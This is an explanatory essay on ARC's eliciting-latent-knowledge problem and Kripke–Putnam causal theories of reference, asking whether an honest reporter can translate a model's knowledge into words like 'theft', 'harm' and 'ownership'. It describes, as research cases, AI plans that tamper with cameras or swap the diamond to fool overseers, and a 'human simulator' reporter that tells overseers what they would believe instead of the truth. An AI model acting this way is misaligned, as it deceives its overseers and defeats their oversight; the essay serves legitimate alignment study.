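# Can causal theories of reference tell an honest AI what "theft", "harm" and "ownership" mean?

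## The honest reporter and the causal theory of reference

Eliciting latent knowledge is the AI safety problem of how to get a machine-learning model to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that its overseers cannot observe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem in December 2021. In the philosophy of language, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the causal theory of reference around 1970. On this theory, a word such as "water" applies to whatever stands in the right causal and historical relation to people's use of the word, even if those people describe the stuff wrongly.

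A model may represent the world in terms that no person uses, so to answer a person's question honestly, it has to translate its beliefs into human words. The translation can be right or wrong only if something determines what those words apply to. The causal theory offers an account of what determines this for "water" and "gold". But people who oversee a powerful model would often want to ask about theft, ownership, safety, harm or health, and it is much less clear that the theory covers those words.

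### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021) describes a toy scenario about the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators designed to protect a diamond from theft. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them. The core of the system is a predictor, a learned model that takes in the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage would be rated highly.

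Many of those action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the predicted footage. But a sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage, the predictor had to compute what a compromised camera would show, so ARC reasons that it must in some sense "know" about the tampering. ARC wanted a method that would hold up in the worst case, and did not want to keep adding sensors to guard the diamond against its own security system. It proposes instead that engineers attach a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

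People can only supply reliable training answers for situations they understand. The obvious plan is to train the reporter on those and hope that it still answers truthfully in situations they don't understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters that would both pass such training perfectly. To make the difference exact, they suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which some depend probabilistically on others. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The predictor's net may instead have one variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that point, and no variable for the diamond's location.

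The honest reporter (ARC calls it the direct translator) computes the human variable from the predictor's variables. It runs through the points, finds the diamond, checks which of the human's options that location falls under, and sets the human variable to match. If p is everything the predictor has inferred and h is the human variable, the honest reporter answers with h = f(p), where f is some translating function. The human simulator does not use most of p. It uses only the footage v, real and predicted, and the actions a to work out what a human who saw them would conclude. In effect, it answers from the human's own probabilities, P(h | v, a).

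The honest reporter and the human simulator give identical answers on easy cases, so the training data don't favour the honest reporter. If the human labellers make mistakes, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes. The two answer differently once the system finds a plan that would fool a person. The honest reporter then says that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says that it's on the pedestal.

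Most of ARC's effort goes into the training problem of finding a penalty or a richer dataset that would make training settle on the honest reporter. A more basic question is what makes f the correct translation, since many functions map the predictor's variables to the human's.

### What a correct translation would have to match

The choice of f looks trivial for the diamond's position because the two ontologies are similar. An ontology here is the set of objects, properties and categories that a person or a model uses to represent the world, and both ontologies include a diamond and some places it could be. ARC considers much worse mismatches. A person might think in terms of rigid bodies while a model represents atoms and the void. A model might forecast the course of a society from principles about memes that make no reference to any individual's beliefs or preferences. ARC worries most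 about models whose inner workings are so messy that nobody would recognise them as abstractions at all.

In the bad cases, even full access to the model's picture of the world doesn't help much. Christiano and colleagues imagine people adopting whatever network predicts best, then discovering that it has no node for "diamond" or "robber". They still think there should be some "correct" reporter. They compare the situation to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in. Once somebody found the true correspondence between the code and ordinary things, it might be obvious that it was true. But they do not want to rely on that hope, and they ask for an account of how anyone would recognise the right correspondence.

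ARC also narrows the problem. It counts a reporter as failing only if the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew the answer was wrong. The situation must also be a central example of, say, tampering, not a borderline case. ARC thinks that whether a camera shows what is really in the room is "not philosophically fraught". That seems right for the camera, but the vault exists to prevent theft, and a search over (x, y, z) coordinates will locate a diamond but won't identify a theft.

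One of ARC's remarks bears on words in general. ARC suggests that it is sufficient for a model to understand a question that it can predict how humans would answer more or less arbitrary hypothetical questions clarifying the terms. This is a decent test of whether a model has grasped a word. It needs care as a standard of correctness, because people can be wrong about what their own words apply to, and the causal theory starts from that possibility.

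### How "water" gets its reference

The causal theory replaced the simpler description theory, on which a speaker associates a word with some properties and the word applies to whatever has all or enough of them. If that were true, it would be easy to state what the honest reporter has to do, which is to find the description in the asker's head and then find what fits it in the model's ontology. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, argued against this theory first for names. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman may know only that he is a famous physicist and be unable to tell him from Murray Gell-Mann. That person still refers to Feynman when using his name, because a chain of speakers connects their use of it to him.

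Kripke then extended the account to natural-kind terms such as "gold", "tiger" and "water". Roughly, someone takes some samples from a lake or a well and declares, in effect, that "water" is the kind of stuff that all or almost all of them belong to. Kripke calls this an initial baptism. Nobody need have held such a ceremony, and Kripke concedes that the story is somewhat artificial. The words "almost all" let people exclude a few odd items later, such as fool's gold in a heap of gold. If the samples turn out to be a real mixture, Kripke expects reactions to vary. People might decide that there are two kinds of gold, or they might drop the word.

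The look and taste of the samples help people recognise more of the stuff, but they don't define the word. Kripke allows that the yellowness of gold might turn out to be an optical illusion, and that an animal could look just like a tiger without being one.

After the baptism, each learner picks up the word from somebody else and intends to use it for the same thing, so people who have never seen gold can still talk about it. A causal chain alone isn't enough to fix reference. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, a chain leads back to the emperor, but the name now refers to the aardvark. Similarly, children who talk about Santa Claus are probably not referring to the historical saint, even though a chain leads back to him. Kripke offered this as a better picture than the description theory and said explicitly that it was not a finished theory.

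The most important part of the theory for a translator is that the samples share a hidden essence, an underlying nature that people can discover. For gold it is having atomic number 79, and for water it is being H2O. Something new belongs to the kind if it has that nature, whatever it looks like. On Kripke's view, the chemists who discovered gold's atomic number found out what the word "gold" had applied to all along, without changing its meaning.

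Putnam makes the same point with his Twin Earth thought experiment, which McDowell retells in *Externalism without Essentialism*. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which its inhabitants call "water", is not H2O but another compound with a long formula, XYZ for short. Putnam concludes that the word applies to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. He holds that this was already so in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. An Earth speaker who travels to Twin Earth, points at a glass of XYZ and calls it "water" has made a mistake, though nothing in the speaker's head or in the glass would reveal it. Putnam adds that ordinary speakers rely on experts to tell the real substance from lookalikes, which he calls the division of linguistic labour.

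Suppose a model that can distinguish H2O from XYZ is answering questions in 1750, and someone shows it a glass of XYZ and asks whether it is water. The human simulator answers yes, because anyone who looked at it and tasted it would say yes. The honest reporter answers no, if Kripke and Putnam are right. Nobody alive could have corrected that answer, and most people would have rejected it. For words like "water", the causal theory supplies the standard of correct translation ARC was asking for, one that doesn't reduce to what people would say on the evidence they have.

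### One sample, many kinds

The account so far has a gap. The glass that somebody points to in the baptism contains water, but that water is also a liquid, a drink, a solvent and a hydrogen compound. Pointing can't determine which of these kinds the speaker is naming. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to name the stuff in the glass as a sample of a particular kind.

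Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, sets out the main replies. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher put a little description back in. On their account, a kind term comes with a range of samples, a range of foils (things the word is not meant for) and a list of observable features that every sample has and no foil has in full. The term refers to things with the inner constitution that helps cause each of those features in every sample and that all the foils lack. Reinikainen thinks no description is necessary, because one property of the sample is "super-explanatory", meaning that it explains many of the others and why they occur together. The molecular structure of water explains its boiling point, freezing point and power as a solvent, while being a drink explains none of these.

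So the hidden essence first selects one kind out of the many that the samples belong to, and then determines which new cases the word applies to. Schloeder points out that both replies have the same consequence: if the samples have no common inner constitution, the baptism fails and the word refers to nothing, although people may go on using it as if it referred to something.

That consequence is harmless when a chemist has made a mistake, but alarming for "theft". Picking a pocket, rustling a cow and skimming from the till are all thefts, but they share nothing like an atomic number. Read strictly, the theory would make "theft" an empty word, which nobody believes. Either thefts share some other kind of unifying nature, or something else determines what the word applies to. Putnam thought his account covered even "pencil".

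Putnam also had a looser idea than Kripke of what makes two samples the same. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same*, points out that philosophers speak of a single Kripke–Putnam theory even though the two men disagreed on this. He sums up the difference as essence for Kripke and interest for Putnam. For Putnam, something is the same liquid as the water around here if it is a liquid and shares that water's important physical properties, and which properties count as important depends on people's interests. He said that our interests may also determine whether a lump of a single isotope of iron is the same substance as ordinary iron, which is a mixture of isotopes.

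McDowell argues that once Putnam gives up essences that hold in every possible world, his verdict about Twin Earth loses its support, partly because interest-relative kinds leave no single notion of "same substance" with which to rule XYZ out. If McDowell is right, this is also a problem for the honest reporter, because a translator who relies on Putnam's version would need to know what the people asking care about, as well as the samples and the chemistry. This complicates the standard for "water" but might make it more usable for "theft", where what people care about plausibly has a lot to do with which cases count.

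Schloeder goes further and denies that even "gold" has its application fixed in advance for every case. He adopts Friedrich Waismann's idea of open texture, that a word can work well and still have a meaning that doesn't decide whether it applies in some new situation. His example is "mother". Until doctors could transfer embryos, the woman who produced the egg and the woman who bore the child were the same woman, and nothing in the use of the word settled which of them it would apply to if they were different. If a baptism had fixed the reference of "mother", there would have to be a right answer. Defenders of the causal theory can reply that "mother" never had a baptism. David Lewis and Max Deutsch both allow that baptisms may introduce only a few words, and that people introduce the rest by descriptions built on those few. That's a fair reply, but it makes the correct translation of most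 words depend on descriptions, which can have gaps.

### Leaning on other speakers

Tyler Burge found a different way for meaning to depend on something outside the speaker's head. In *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979), he describes a patient who has many ordinary, true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years in his wrists and fingers. The patient also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this can't be, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

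Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same bodily history and experiences, in a community where doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including ones in the thigh. Burge says the patient in that community has no beliefs about arthritis, not even the false belief that he has it in his thigh, because his word doesn't mean arthritis. What he thinks differs between the two cases only because the people around him use the word differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* uses "social externalism" for the general view that what we believe and intend depends on the norms of our social surroundings.

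When the patient gives way, he shows deference, a speaker's readiness to let other speakers, experts or authorities settle what a word applies to. Deference does not require a hidden essence. The doctor corrects the patient by appealing to the word's standard use, and Burge remarks that any dictionary would have done as well. The arthritis case therefore seems to extend Putnam's result from "water" to words such as "theft". Philosophers have commonly taken it as proof that the result holds for every general term, but McKinsey (1992) denies that Burge's examples establish so general a claim.

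Even if they do, deference can settle what a speaker means only as far as the experts have settled it. The doctor could correct the patient because the established use of "arthritis" already excluded ailments of the thigh. If doctors had disagreed about this, the patient would have had no definite usage to defer to.

### The courier

A case of this sort could arise in the SmartVault. Suppose a courier removes the diamond at night. In variant A, someone forged the transfer papers. In variant B, the signature is real, but whether the signer's authority had lapsed depends on how the company's rules are read. In variant C, the owner ordered the removal. In each variant, the owner's staff ask the reporter whether the removal was theft.

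The diamond can follow the same path in all three variants, and the footage can match frame for frame. The honest reporter gives the same answer in each when asked where the diamond is, but it can't do so when asked whether there was a theft. In variant A, it looks clear that somebody stole the diamond, even if the forgery also fooled the courier, while variant C is clearly not theft. The model can tell them apart if it has kept track of who forged what and who gave which order. Those are facts about the world, and good forgeries could hide them from every human observer, so the difference between the honest reporter and the human simulator matters here just as it did for the camera. But they are facts about people, papers and permissions. "Theft" is an institutional term, a word whose application depends on rules or practices that people accept, and no analysis of the diamond or the courier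 would reveal a hidden essence of theft.

Variant B is harder. Suppose the model knows the position of every atom in the building, the full text of the company's rules, the date the signer's appointment ran out, and what everyone involved believed that night. The two readings of the rules remain, and they seem to give different answers. One reading may be better, and a careful lawyer might show that it is. Or "theft" may require an intention that nobody in the story had, in which case the lapse makes no difference. Or the question may be open until somebody with the authority to decide it does so. The staff need a yes or a no, but finding out more about the diamond won't show which of these possibilities is right.

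## ARC's borderline cases: a strawberry, a chair and miasma

ARC foresaw questions like the one in variant B and deliberately excluded them from its problem. Christiano and colleagues ask only for narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking, in situations where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. Their sketch of the training code includes a function that picks questions, with a note that each should be one a human thinks has an unambiguous answer. To cope with imperfect labels, they also suggest that the trainer compare an answer A with an alternative A′ and give A a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise.

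The restriction applies to situations, not to particular words. If someone quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one, ARC counts that as a central example of robbery. If someone replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, ARC calls that a non-central example, and failing there wouldn't count against a method. By the same reasoning, "theft" is in scope for the forged papers (variant A) and the owner's order (variant C). It is out of scope for the lapsed signing authority (variant B), at least if the question of whether that is theft is as open as it looks.

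The problem with how ARC states the restriction is that a person may think a question is unambiguous when a fully informed person would not. The staff in variant B see a genuine signature and may find the question easy. Only the model has the information that the signer's authority may have lapsed, and without it the staff can't see that the question is hard. So people can't keep borderline questions out just by being careful about what they ask, and the reporter would have to detect the ones it gets.

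ARC defends the restriction on practical grounds, saying it makes sense to start with the clear cases even if someone has to solve the harder problem later. It also thinks that narrow answers may be enough for safety. If AI systems can keep people safe, those people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. And ARC says that once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. That's plausible for "alive" but much less so for "owner", because companies often argue about who had authority to sign when nothing catastrophic has happened.

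### What ARC told its readers

When ARC announced the report on the forum LessWrong, readers asked about ambiguity. One of them, Ramana Kumar, distinguished two difficulties. People might be unable to tell from the observations that a state is bad, or the state might be so strange that they would need to think further to decide what the right answer is. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, replied that ARC was leaving the strange states aside, with one exception. If a robber used technology that nobody could explain to a human, ARC would still want the right answer as long as the human could understand the outcome, which is that the diamond is gone.

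Her co-author Mark Xu wanted answers about the diamond no matter how alien the world becomes. He described narrow questions as ones that the state of the world always resolves, and suggested thinking of this as "an empirical claim about diamonds". This framing is useful because we can make the same claim about other words and check it. For "theft", variant B looks like a counterexample, since both readings of the rules remain even when we know all the facts.

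Paul Christiano, the third author, preferred to say that particular properties are ambiguous in a given state, rather than that the whole state is. That fits the courier case, since on the same night it can be clear where the diamond is and unclear whether anyone stole it. He admitted that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but he didn't think it needed one yet, because the known training methods fail in cases where nobody would dispute the answer. He wrote that if the only counterexamples left were borderline ones, it would seem important to define the concepts more precisely.

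Another reader, Charlie Steiner, was less comfortable with this. He argued that whether something is the same diamond depends partly on how people model the world, so one can't assume that the sameness is "out there in the diamond". He expected trouble if any optimisation pressure favoured the cases where the details of the human model matter. The SmartVault's search for highly rated plans applies this kind of pressure. If the overseers reject every plan that the reporter labels as theft, the search is pushed towards plans that narrowly avoid that label.

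### Why the chair looks the same

The report does discuss some borderline cases, but it turns them into a question about the causal history behind an appearance, which Christiano and colleagues say is what they really care about. Suppose the predicted footage shows people living normal lives. The simple story is that the AI met their needs and kept them safe, they carried on as usual, and a working camera recorded it. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, actors might be playing the happy residents, or tiny computers might be controlling some of the residents' neurons. In each of these cases, the scene looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way. The reporter has to distinguish the simple story from the others. When the simple story is false, the reporter must not tell it, but it doesn't have to describe what happened instead. ARC would even accept "it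 just happened by chance" as an answer.

In the clearest example, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, while its overseers think in terms of solid objects that stay put. An overseer asks whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. ARC thinks the AI ought to say yes, even if nothing in its own picture of the world stays the same for a minute. The overseer uses "the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05, and that explanation is correct.

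If someone took the chair away at 7:05 and put a carefully chosen lookalike in its place, the explanation is wrong, and the reporter must not say that the chair has been there the whole time and that nothing has happened to it. The same is true if someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute. People could then reasonably disagree about whether it is still the same chair, as philosophers have long disagreed about the ship of Theseus, whose owners gradually replace every plank. ARC doesn't need to take a side. A reporter can say that a ship looks much the same after years of repairs because the people repairing it tend to pick similar parts.

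ARC takes this further with the example of an AI asked to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. ARC requires the AI to answer correctly how the thing got there, but not whether it is really a strawberry, because it isn't clear which patterns of atoms count as one. If the AI made it by some process alien to people, the best explanation in human terms may be that the atoms randomly came together or that "something beyond your ken happened". That is very different from saying that somebody picked it from a strawberry plant.

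"Strawberry plant" has unclear boundaries too, since the AI might have built something from scratch with the right DNA. ARC's answer is to keep asking why the plant exists. An ordinary plant grew from a seed, the seed came from another plant, and so on back to an undisputed strawberry plant that existed before the AI did anything strange.

Kripke's account of gold also leads back to samples that nobody disputes, but his chain connects speakers, while ARC's connects a strawberry to the plants it came from. ARC contrasts its approach with trying to learn which patterns of atoms to classify as strawberries, so it is offering a way for people to get what they need from the reporter without a theory of what "strawberry" refers to.

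The reporter is only responsible for explanations that people already have. In ARC's example, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. If tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards 7, ARC is content for the reporter to call it randomness, because the person asking never had a more detailed explanation in mind. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says Paris, people assume that he remembers this. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and works out the answer for him, it is unambiguously wrong to say that he answered "because he learned the answer in school".

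### Miasma and the normal reason

ARC comes much closer to a causal theory of reference in its miasma example, where the overseers believe that miasma causes flu and the AI believes that viruses do. ARC says it would never accept this as a compelling counterexample to a training method, because the overseers' idea of miasma isn't rich enough to support unambiguous statements. It considers the case more a philosophical problem than a machine-learning one. Still, its intuition is that if ten people fall ill at a party, and the overseers can explain such a cluster only by miasma, the reporter should say that miasma was present. If a bioterrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list, ARC thinks the reporter should say that there was no miasma, even though the overseers would have inferred it.

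So the word applies to whatever produces the pattern that people used it to explain, even though they describe that thing wrongly. This is similar to Putnam's view. The answer works here because flu outbreaks have a common cause. If the overseers also blamed miasma for cholera and malaria, the cases would have no single cause, and the reporter would face the problem Schloeder raises about samples with nothing in common. Even when the answer works, it can mislead people, because a person who hears that there was miasma at the party will probably open the windows and feel safe.

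In a note, ARC describes the correct translation as the result of applying two functions, one from the predictor's variables to reality and the other from reality to the human's variables. It admits that it cannot say precisely what these functions should do, or even why anyone should expect them to exist. The miasma case shows why the second function is difficult. When the human's picture is partly wrong, someone has to decide which part of reality the human's variable stands for.

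ARC later tried to do without this translation step. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano (2022) proposed looking for the normal reason behind a regularity, such as the predicted footage looking as though the diamond stayed in the vault. ARC would use training data without any tampering to find an explanation of why the footage looks that way, then test whether the same explanation still applies for a new plan. This keeps the idea behind the chair, but nobody has to say what "diamond" refers to in the model's ontology.

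In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver objected that in typical important cases, people want something to happen for unusual reasons. They may want something new, such as a cure for cancer, rather than to keep a diamond where it is. In that case, it doesn't help to know that the result didn't come about in the normal way.

Since then, ARC has moved further from the original question. In an overview of its research, ARC describes most approaches in the 2021 report as alternatives it no longer pursues. In a newer post on ARC's site, one researcher, giving a personal view, describes a plan to monitor training, detect structure as it enters the model, and use this to estimate safety-relevant properties of the model's behaviour. Somebody still has to specify those properties, and a property like "steals nothing" would bring the old problem back.

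### A chain of title

Ownership seems well suited to ARC's method of tracing things back. Lawyers can establish who owns something by following its chain of title, the series of transfers from an undisputed earlier holder to the person who claims it now. ARC's method similarly traces a strawberry back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. A reporter might therefore avoid the question of who "really" owns the diamond and just explain how its current holder got it.

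A strawberry seed grows into a strawberry plant whatever anybody thinks about it, but a transfer passes on ownership only if it is valid, and validity is not a causal property. Suppose a thief sells the diamond to a buyer who doesn't know it is stolen. The original owner still owns it under a rule that nobody can pass on a better title than they have, but the buyer owns it under a rule that protects people who buy in good faith. The diamond's path, the payment and the beliefs of everyone involved in the sale can be identical under both rules.

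Rules have causes too. A legislature voted for a statute on a certain day, or a company's board adopted its rules at a certain meeting, and a reporter can trace these events to find out which rule applies. But the adoption must also be valid, which means the right people voted in the right way under some earlier rule about voting. If this chain ends anywhere, it ends in something that people accept, whereas the strawberry's chain ends in a plant. Knowing which rule applies also doesn't settle how to read it, which is the whole difficulty in variant B.

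Looking for abnormal causes doesn't help either. A manager who steals by signing the same release form he signs every day is using the normal mechanism. In variant C, the diamond leaves at night for an unusual reason, but nobody steals anything. When a signer's authority lapses at midnight, the ink and the diamond behave just as they did a minute earlier.

The rule for miasma doesn't work for theft either. Theft often explains why something is missing and its owner is calling the police. But the same pattern would follow a lawful repossession that the owner had forgotten about, and it doesn't appear when nobody notices a theft.

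History can be part of what a word is about without fixing what the word refers to. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and an identical burn from a lamp is not one, so anyone who calls a burn a sunburn is making a claim about its past. By contrast, if Kripke is right, people's past dealings with samples fixed what "water" refers to, but something can be water whatever its history. H2O that a chemist made this morning is still water.

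Whether an event is a theft, like whether a burn is a sunburn, depends partly on what came before it, such as who owned the thing and whether they agreed to let it go. It doesn't follow that a causal chain leading back to earlier thefts determines which events the word "theft" applies to. ARC's method gets the reporter to tell the truth about the history, but it doesn't specify which histories count as theft.

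### The courier again

In variant A, this is enough. The staff believe the diamond left because the company released it, but someone forged the papers. A reporter that repeats the staff's explanation gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and so does one that answers "no" when they ask whether there was a theft. In variant C, the owner's order explains the removal. If the order never reached the staff, a human simulator might report a theft, because the staff would infer one from the empty pedestal. The honest reporter has information about the order and answers that there was no theft.

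In variant B, the reporter can answer every causal question the staff think of. The signature is real, the signer held the post until a particular date, and the courier believed the papers. The problem returns when the staff ask whether the diamond left because the company authorised it, since "authorised" is unclear in the same way as "theft". ARC's method still rules out saying that an authorised signer released the diamond and that nothing about it was unusual, just as it rules out saying that nothing happened to the chair. If the reporter tells the staff that the appointment had lapsed, they at least know what they have to decide.

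But the method doesn't make the reporter say this when the staff only want a yes or a no. ARC's forgiving scoring gives both answers a loss of 0, because neither is unambiguously worse than the other. One reporter could say "theft" in every such case and another could say "no theft", and both would pass. A cautious overseer could reject any plan that isn't clearly free of theft. That may be sensible for a vault, but it would block too many purchases if the system ran a company's purchasing, where doubts about who may sign what are routine.

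Christiano and colleagues explicitly set this kind of problem aside. They mention model splintering, the problem of carrying goals over from one model of the world to another, given a partial translation that already covers the narrow questions. They call this the "other half" of ontology identification.

### What an invented case can prove

Variant B, the chair and the strawberry are all made up. ARC deliberately works with invented cases. It treats research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a world where the method fails. That world must be consistent and physically possible, but it doesn't have to be likely. ARC defends this by saying that methods that work on human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, before anyone can develop new ones.

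One such case is enough to refute the claim that a method always works, but it doesn't show how often the method fails. A reviewer of ARC's report found the approach strange for this reason and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they are likely to reduce the chance of misalignment. The same limit applies to a more recent theorem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem is compatible with such training producing honest agents most of the time.

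If the question in Variant B really is open, a complete and truthful history can leave it undecided whether something was theft. The example doesn't show how often this happens. ARC's exclusion of borderline questions matters little if they are rare and a great deal if people have to deal with them every week. Finding out how common they are would take a study of how people apply these words and what disputes they have had to settle, not more stories about couriers.

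## Arguments about artifact and institutional words

Putnam thought his account applied to the great majority of nouns, including "pencil". Suppose we discovered that pencils are organisms. Putnam thought pencils would then have turned out to be alive, not that there had never been any. If he is right, "pencil" can't just mean "a thing people make for writing", because nobody makes the pencils in this story. On his account, the word applies to whatever has the same nature as the things we have been calling pencils, and we could be wrong about that nature, as people once were about water.

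Pencils and thefts are not much alike, but neither would exist without people and their purposes. If the causal theory works for "pencil", it might also work for "theft", and the standard for translating both words correctly would then be the same as for "water".

### Pencils and doorstops

Stephen Schwartz replied in 1978 and 1980 that pencils have no hidden nature. Bianchi quotes the main passages in *Kind terms and semantic uniformity*. In Schwartz's view, something is a pencil because of its form and function, which anybody can see. He compares pencils to water as it would be if chemists had found nothing common to all bodies of water. People would have kept using the word for whatever looked and behaved like water. Artifact words work this way from the start, because nobody who learns "pencil" presumes that pencils share an underlying nature. So Schwartz kept the causal theory for words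 like "tiger" and returned to the description theory for words like "pencil". Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who defend the causal theory, also wrote that Putnam "goes way too far" here.

Hilary Kornblith defended Putnam with a story about a Martian anthropologist. The Martian sees a doorstop, has no idea what it is for, and names that kind of thing "glug". The word now seems to refer to doorstops, even though the Martian doesn't know what makes something a doorstop. Presumably its function does, and that function would determine what "glug" refers to, just as being H2O determines what "water" refers to.

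Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, calls function by far the most popular account of what unites an artifact kind, but she doubts it works. If a thing's function is what it can do, a broken screwdriver isn't a screwdriver, and a metal snow-coaster shaped like a wok is a wok. If its function is what its maker intended it to do, a chair meant only for show isn't a chair. And works of art may have no common function.

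Bianchi thinks the causal theory can do without any such nature. He defends what he calls Semantic Uniformity, the principle that all common nouns work in the same way. He says it would be bizarre if names of people worked differently from names of lakes, so anyone who wants to treat some common nouns differently from others needs a good reason. He treats a kind term as a name for a kind, which speakers pass on as they do a person's name. A kind is any grouping of individuals that someone found interesting enough to name. It can be as superficial as Schwartz says pencils are, and people who know nothing about pencils can still use the word to talk about them.

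Schwartz also argued that similarity to a sample isn't what makes "pencil" apply to something. Bianchi answers that the same is true of some natural-kind terms, since chemists can name an element in the periodic table before anyone has found a sample of it.

This defence relies on a weak requirement for what counts as a kind, which leaves it unclear which kind a word names. For example, one grouping includes ordinary pencils and the stylus that comes with a tablet computer, while another includes the pencils but not the stylus. "Pencil" may name one of them, but nothing in Bianchi's account determines which. He acknowledges that the general difficulty, the qua problem, is perhaps the biggest one the causal account still faces.

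Diego Marconi takes an intermediate position. As Bianchi notes, he denies that even artifact words all work in the same way. One of Bianchi's examples makes this plausible, although he uses it to make a point about the things rather than the words. LSD and sofas are both artifacts, but a chemist can decide whether a new sample is LSD by checking its molecular structure, and there is no such test for a sofa.

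### Being wrong and being undecided

The debate conflates two claims. One is that we could all be wrong about what pencils are. The other is that pencils have a hidden essence that determines whether something new is a pencil. The claims are easy to confuse because both are true of water.

The Martian's doorstop supports only the first claim, by showing that someone can refer to a kind without understanding it. If a brick happens to be holding a door open, the Martian can discover whether it is a glug only by finding out whether we would call it a doorstop, and we may not have a settled view. Putnam's organisms don't support the second claim either. He imagines that pencils share a biology and asks what we would say. This may show that "pencil" would pick out pencils by a hidden essence if they had one, but real pencils are made of wood and graphite.

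The two claims matter to the honest reporter for different reasons. If people can be wrong about what their words apply to, the honest reporter's answers can differ from the human simulator's even for words like "pencil" and "owner". The second claim would help where the existing use of a word doesn't settle whether it applies, as seems to happen in variant B, the case of the courier and the signer whose authority may have lapsed. Schwartz could be wrong about error and still be right that nothing hidden will settle a case like that.

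### Why a group can't be wholly wrong about its own institutions

Thomasson attacks the first claim too, at least in its most general form. She starts with institutions and with John Searle's account of them. Searle says that people create institutional facts by collectively accepting rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". His example is that bills issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money in the United States. Thomasson turns this into a principle about any institutional kind K:

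x is K if and only if there is a set of conditions C such that (1) the group accepts that anything meeting C is K, and (2) x meets C.

She takes this to be a necessary truth about what institutions are. Suppose a group accepts that anything meeting certain conditions is money, and some piece of paper meets them. Then the paper satisfies both parts of the principle, so it is money. The group could not discover that those conditions were never enough, because accepting them makes them enough. Conversely, if any money exists, the group must accept some condition for being money, and by the previous step that condition is sufficient. So the group can't be completely ignorant of what money is.

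Gold, by contrast, existed before anyone had a view about it, and everything people believed about its nature might have been false. Thomasson concludes that a purely causal theory can't fully explain how words like "money" refer when the group itself uses them, because such words have nothing to refer to until people accept some substantive rule.

Thomasson states a second principle for institutional things that aren't physical objects, such as laws and corporations. When legislators raise their hands under the right conditions, they create a law, but the law isn't the same thing as their hands or any piece of paper. A signature seems to transfer ownership in much the same way.

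Her argument about artifacts is different because a lone inventor can make one without collective agreement. She uses "artifact" to mean something a person made intentionally, under some description. She argues that the maker needs a substantive concept of the thing, and that intending to make "one of these" isn't enough. The maker of the first knife had no earlier knives to copy. A player can turn a penny into a chess pawn just by intending it to be one, but someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can't.

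The maker's intention also has to largely succeed. A potter who tries to make a cup has not made one if the clay flies off the wheel, but a cup that leaks is still a cup, though it may be a bad one. Anything that is a cup therefore largely fits its maker's concept of a cup, so makers can't be massively wrong about the kind of thing they make.

This is fairly strong for what Thomasson calls strict kinds, such as double-breasted waistcoats and Peking duck, where everyone in the trade shares one concept. For loose kinds, such as bottles, keys and dresses, she requires only that a maker's concept largely match that of some earlier makers, so these kinds can change over time. Keys have changed from pieces of metal into plastic cards. Knickerbockers, a kind of men's breeches, developed into sportswear and, separately, into women's underwear.

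For loose kinds, Thomasson's principle gives only a necessary condition, so it doesn't determine whether the things at the two ends of such a history belong to the same kind. She calls where to draw that line "a relatively boring issue" that depends largely on our interests. The honest reporter would have trouble with this kind of question, even if it is boring for a theory of what artifacts are.

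James Nelson gave an example that seems to refute Thomasson's claim that makers can't be massively wrong about what they make. Aliens made all our pencils as devices for monitoring people, and they created the illusion that the devices write. Everyone who thought they were making pencils was therefore massively wrong about them. Thomasson replies that the aliens are the makers in this story, and they had monitoring devices in mind, so there are no pencils at all. Her claim is consistent with people being wrong about whether they are makers.

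### What people can still get wrong

Thomasson's conclusion still leaves an honest reporter a lot to tell people about their own institutions. Every shopkeeper and bank clerk who handles a perfect forgery of a twenty-dollar bill takes it for money. They understand the rule for what counts as money but are mistaken about this bill, because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing never issued it. If a model had traced the bill to the forger's basement, the honest reporter would tell the shopkeepers it was forged, which they could not have worked out by looking at it. The forged transfer papers in variant A are the same sort of case.

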